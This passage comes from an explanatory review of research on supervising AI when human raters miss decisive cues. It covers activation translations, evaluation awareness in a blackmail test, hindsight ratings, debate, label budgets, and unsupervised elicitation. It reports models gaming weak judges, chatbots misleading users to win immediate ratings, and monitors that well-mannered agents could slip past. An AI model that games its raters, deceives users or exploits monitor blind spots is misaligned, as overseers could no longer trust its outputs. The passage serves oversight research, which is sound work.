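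Researchers can test whether a model is using what a translation of its activity describes by editing the translation and changing the activity to match. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a starving rabbit, the translation at the end of the previous line already mentioned the rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In the odd-number test, they edited the translation to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and the model gave odd numbers far more often. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the word the researchers were hoping for. This result is good evidence that the translation had captured something the model was using.

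Omissions are harder to test for. The reconstruction score weights all variation in the activation equally, whether or not it affects the output. An unseen cue could decide the answer yet account for only 1% of the variation. Describing it would then raise the score by about 0.01 at most, and the verbalizer might score higher by using its limited text to describe something else.

The verbalizer also first learned from summaries that another Claude model wrote after reading the input. It therefore began by describing what a reader would notice, which is uncomfortably close to what a human simulator does. Training against the reconstructor helps, but the verbalizer still sometimes quotes the input word for word. It may also be unable to put some information into words. Earlier work suggests that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can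 detect it.

Tests for evaluation awareness show why translations are useful and why it is risky to assume that a model did not use a cue just because the translations don't mention it. The researchers marked a transcript as aware if the translation of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggested that the model thought it was being tested. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only two of 50 real coding sessions met the standard, and both were conversations about designing tests. Making the test prompts more realistic often lowered the measured awareness and never raised it.

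In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the translations revealed less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The replies were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 tokens chosen at random for translation usually missed the passage where the model stated its suspicion. Translating every token would have taken a lot of computation, because each translation requires about 500 tokens of text, and the researchers consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of long tasks therefore have to guess where in the transcript the decisive cue affected the model.

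## Supervision that relies less on what raters can see

The best tools for finding unseen cues still miss some, so developers also need supervision that works when nobody has identified the cue. They can label cases with what happened later, give raters a fuller view, stop the model from using certain cues, or do without raters' labels. Each approach relies less on what raters perceive and more on something else, such as patients' accounts of their pain or the accuracy of a simulator.

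### Labels from patients instead of radiologists

In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible because doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations.

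In 2021, Emma Pierson, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues looked for such damage by training a neural network to predict the pain each patient had reported in a knee, instead of the radiologist's grade. They trained it on 25,049 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of other patients.

On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade and 6.1 points among patients for whom the network predicted the same pain. The grade therefore explained 9% of the racial gap, and the network's prediction explained 43%. The network's prediction also explained more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between more and less educated patients (30%, compared with 8%).

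Knee pain scores don't depend on what radiologists notice, so a model trained on those scores can learn to use a texture in the bone that no radiologist has noticed.

The network's predictions tracked pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, which it could not have done only by detecting race in the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. The mix of patients in the training data also affected how much of the racial gap a network explained. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average.

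The researchers couldn't determine which features of the X-rays the network used. Its predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers estimate that replacing the grade with the network's measure would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%, but the study can't show whether those patients would benefit.

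Outcome labels also have errors. A patient under stress may report more pain from the same knee. If the stress is unrelated to anything in the film, it only adds noise, but if it correlates with a visible feature, the model will learn that feature as a sign of a bad knee. Outcomes are also scarce. According to slides on the study from the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' pain are much harder to find. Some outcomes take years to arrive, and others exist only for some cases, such as defendants whom a judge released. Nobody records an outcome for much of what chatbots and agents do. If a research summary omits an awkward finding, for example, nothing may happen later to reveal it.

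### Asking users after they know the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice affects that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating later, or simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater first.

Let $s$ be the facts that matter, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and let $a$ be what the user does, such as buying it. $U(s,a)$ is the value of the result to the user. After the conversation the user holds beliefs $b(s)$, while a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation assigns probabilities $W(s)$. The two kinds of rating are then roughly

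$$\text{immediate: } \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \sum_s W(s)\,U(s,a)$$

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by giving the user false beliefs, but those beliefs don't raise the hindsight rating and usually lower it by leading the user to a worse choice.

The main experiment used a chatbot as a shopping assistant. Each customer had a requirement and chose among three products, but only the chatbot had the full table of product features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable one scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after customers learned more about what they had bought. A larger language model played the customers during training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version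 or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people liked the two versions about equally, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. Similar feedback would help with the software installer that hides its errors, because a user who tries to run CUDA the next day will find it missing. This feedback also doesn't require a model of what the rater believed, as Lang and Forré's correction does.

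Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do little harm because nothing the chatbot tells the user can affect them. This is only partly right, because training can still teach the chatbot which mistakes the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a cheap television will last ten years, the chatbot will earn reward every time it recommends that television. The shop was also easy to simulate, since a table listed the facts. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

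Some bad advice has no consequence that the user can see. In the study with real shoppers, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the products. Feedback like this wouldn't penalize a chatbot for talking someone out of a good purchase, similar to how Williams and colleagues' booking model learned to dissuade users from taking trips.

### Debate when the judge lacks the evidence

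In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge only has to recognize the decisive evidence when a debater points it out, not find it.

Many of the early debate experiments used questions about long stories. Short debates didn't make judges more accurate in the first of these, but debate did help in a 2023 experiment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the 2023 team's explanation, which was that their judges couldn't read the story at all, could question the debaters, and could let the debate run until they were ready to decide.

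*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because consultants gained more from the extra skill when arguing for the wrong answer. Ordinary RLHF is closer to consultancy, since the rater hears only from the model under evaluation.

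Debaters in this kind of experiment could quote the hidden story, so the judge saw the passages that mattered, but a picture is harder to quote. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), pairs of models that could process images debated questions about pictures before a judge that could process only text. The judge was given the models' descriptions of the picture and their arguments. The models debated only the questions on which they disagreed.

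On its disputed questions, the weakest model was right 31% of the time by itself, and the judge was right 59% of the time after hearing its debates. The strongest model was right 55% of the time by itself, and debate raised this to 60.5%, hardly better than the 59.9% the judge reached by questioning that model alone. The judge was also a reasoning model with more than four times as many parameters as the debaters, so although it was blind, it may have been better at spotting bad arguments.

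Debates like these don't help when both models make the same mistake, because the models then agree and no debate takes place. This is a real limitation if Goel and colleagues are right that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

Debate helps with a cue the judge can't perceive only if a debater can link it to evidence the judge can check. Suppose one AI argues that a knee is diseased because of a texture in the bone, and the other denies that the texture is there. A radiologist judging the debate who can't see the texture can rely only on what the two AIs say. The debate becomes useful if one of them can point to an MRI or an earlier film of the same knee that supports its claim.

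### Critics for judges who can see the work

Debate might also help a judge who has all the evidence but less skill or knowledge than the AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people judging claims about little-known science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each claim. Both had far more knowledge of the subjects than the judges did, but neither had documents that the judges couldn't see.

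Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. About half of the judges began with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a mistaken one, so the researchers could measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them. Listening to a single consultant didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Weighted voting among several judges worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Despite these gains, a judge who is right 58% of the time on a two-way choice is a poor source of labels. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but this was far from statistically significant.

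AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the work much less once they had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairings aren't enough to establish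 a rule, but it is sensible that a critic would help when it is more skilled than the judge and the judge checks its claims. If the critic's advantage came from a cue the judge can't perceive, the judge couldn't do that checking.

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that did not exist.

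Training puts more pressure on a judge, because the model can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve competition mathematics problems and to act as a critic, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver received a reward of $r$, its share of the votes, and the critic received $1-r$.

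Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which was more important than the higher peak. Burns and colleagues needed true labels to know when to stop training, and developers without them need a method that does no harm if they train for too long.

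This worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. A critic can often explain a mathematical slip in 150 words but may need more for a flaw in a long research project.

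### Dividing a budget between good and cheap labels

Sometimes raters can get a full view of a case, but only at great expense. A hospital could order an MRI for every knee in its training data, or order a few and rely on X-ray grades for the rest. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a budget between the two kinds of label.

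They priced a correct label at \$1 and an unreliable one, supplied by a small language model, at 10 cents. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the unreliable labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The table gives averages over three yes-or-no tasks.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | All |
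| \$65 | 70% | All |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | None |

When the budget is very small, it is better to buy many cheap labels, because the few good ones it could buy aren't enough to teach the task. With a large budget, buying cheap labels is a waste. At \$257, an intermediate budget, the best plan was to spend roughly half on each. Cheap labels first teach the model roughly what the task is, but additional ones soon add little, and good labels then improve the model further.

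The prices are only meant as a ratio, and real expert labels can cost far more than a dollar. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, ten examples were enough to bring GPT-4o mini to 92% accuracy, presumably because it already contained the knowledge and only had to be trained to give the answers the researchers wanted. Here the model trains directly on the true answers, whereas Li and Cai use true answers to help developers choose among supervisors.

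Mallen and Belrose also tried saving the good labels for the cases the model was least certain about after training on the cheap labels. This helped slightly at some budgets. It could fail badly when labelers cannot see the relevant cue. If a radiologist labels every knee with a normal joint space healthy, a model trained on those labels will be confident that all such knees are healthy, including the diseased ones, so none of them would get an MRI. A hospital that suspects such errors should choose at least some of the knees for MRI at random.

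Good labels can also contain more than a yes or no. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a reward model on an expert's detailed written feedback and trained a language model against it, then collected new feedback on the results and updated the reward model. When they used this method to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, it improved as much as when the expert graded every output, but with a tenth as many expert judgments. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much easier to exploit.

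The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger AI, so the experiments show how to make good supervision go further, but not how to get it when the model is more capable than everyone. The savings also depend on the expert noticing what matters. A radiologist who cannot see the texture cue would give detailed feedback about the joint space but leave the texture out.

### Taking cues away from the model

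Developers can also keep their existing labels and stop the model from using cues that raters can't check. A reaching robot trained by Tien and colleagues improved drastically when they removed irrelevant features from its reward model.

Whether removing a cue helps depends on what the cue predicts. The faint streak on some knee films predicts the radiologists' mistakes, so a model trained on their labels does better without it. The bone texture predicts disease, so removing it can add errors. If developers have true labels and the texture marks the one in five knees with a normal joint space that are diseased, blocking it adds 20 errors for every 100 knees with a normal joint space. If the labels come from radiologists who ignore the texture, blocking it adds no errors, but only because the model wasn't using it. Developers can't tell from the radiologists' labels whether a cue predicts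 disease or the radiologists' mistakes.

When developers can name the cue, they can train a second network to recover it from the first network's internal features, and penalize the first network whenever the second succeeds. This requires a record of the cue, which hospitals often have for race but which doesn't exist for a texture nobody has noticed.

Developers could block cues that they can't name by letting the model use only signs that raters can verify. One network would measure the joint space, the bony outgrowths and the other signs on a knee film, and a simple formula would turn those measurements into a prediction, so a radiologist could check every step. In Pierson and colleagues' study, the grade and the other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's pain predictions. A hospital that insisted on signs its radiologists could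 verify would lose the other 27%, which may include some noise but probably also contains much of what made the network better than the grade at explaining the racial gap.

Removing a cue may also stop working when a model is used at a new site. Yang and colleagues' corrections for demographic shortcuts in medical images often failed at new hospitals. Developers fit a correction to the patients and equipment they have at the time. Lotter found that technical settings affect how models predict race, which suggests that a correction could fail because another hospital's machines present the same cue in a form it didn't cover.

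Removing the cue can still be useful. The models that did best at those hospitals tended to encode the least demographic information, so developers choosing a model for use elsewhere may do better to judge models by how much of the cue they still encode than by how small the gap is where they were trained.

### Labels without raters

A language model trained only to predict text has already learned a great deal about what is true, what is helpful and how different people write. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) presents a method meant to elicit this knowledge without human labels. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has the model label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together.

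Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, with labels $y_i$ of "true" or "false". ICM looks for the labels with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

$P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to one label after reading all the other examples with their labels. The sum is high when every label is easy to guess from the rest, a property the researchers call mutual predictability. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labeled "true". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

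Suppose there are four examples and $\alpha$ is 50. If the model gives each label a 90% chance after reading the others, the first part of the score is about −21. If the labels follow no pattern the model recognizes and each gets a 60% chance, the first part is about −102. Labeling every example "true" would also make the labels very predictable, and the ban on contradictions is meant to prevent that.

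Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

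Models trained on ICM's labels were almost as accurate as models trained on true labels, scoring 77% compared with 78% at checking mathematics and 91% compared with 92% at recognizing common misconceptions. The ICM-trained models were 68% accurate at judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% for models trained on ordinary human labels.

The test closest to the problem of unseen cues was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five people were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, about the same as training on the true answers. The model could evidently use cues in the writing that these people missed, so their labels would have been a poor way to teach it. Wen's team chose the task to study abilities beyond those of human raters, not to make models better at guessing gender.

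They also used the method to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, which may share blind spots with the people who supplied its training data.

ICM can't find a concept that doesn't stand out to the model. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in how the model judges poems favors mentions of the sun.

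A worse failure would be for ICM to find a coherent concept other than the one developers want. Its score measures whether labels are predictable and free of contradictions, not whether they are true. Labels that recorded what most people believe could score just as well, and would amount to the human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues. The result on common misconceptions is reassuring, since labels based on popular belief would have done badly. But plenty of published text corrects those misconceptions, and none exists for mistakes that people haven't discovered.

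### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied several methods that use no labels, along with easy-to-hard training, in which developers train a model on easy questions that people can label reliably and hope it generalizes to hard ones. For the easy questions, the model had to say which of two numbers was larger.

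In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding stray punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. The methods seem to have followed whichever feature was most salient to the model.

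Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Although the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

Rare problems were also hard to detect. In one test, the methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were at least 99% safe examples, as would usually be the case in practice. No method that used those data had an AUC above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which does not use them, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

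The researchers also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but every method was about equally confident about both. One method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to the team's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

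It seems natural to combine the approaches, using easy questions to indicate which concept developers want and unlabeled hard ones to show the model what that concept looks like in difficult cases. Canavan and colleagues tried this by training linear probes, each on both goals at once. They also pooled the outputs of many probes, hoping that at least some would reflect the truth. One pooled method classified the fact-checked statements by truth rather than politics, but it failed on a similar test with online comments. No method, combined or otherwise, did well on all three kinds of challenge.

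These experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and the team ran a related method that takes less compute than ICM, not ICM itself. Newer models may have a clearer concept of truth. However, the researchers made the tests easier by using the correct answers to decide which of a probe's two groups of statements was true. A probe trained without labels can separate the statements but can't determine which group is true.

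Developers who really had no correct answers couldn't do that or measure how far a method had gone wrong. A company might use one of these methods to catch AI agents breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the method had learned to flag suspicious-sounding language instead, its reports could look reasonable until an agent that wrote politely caused serious harm.
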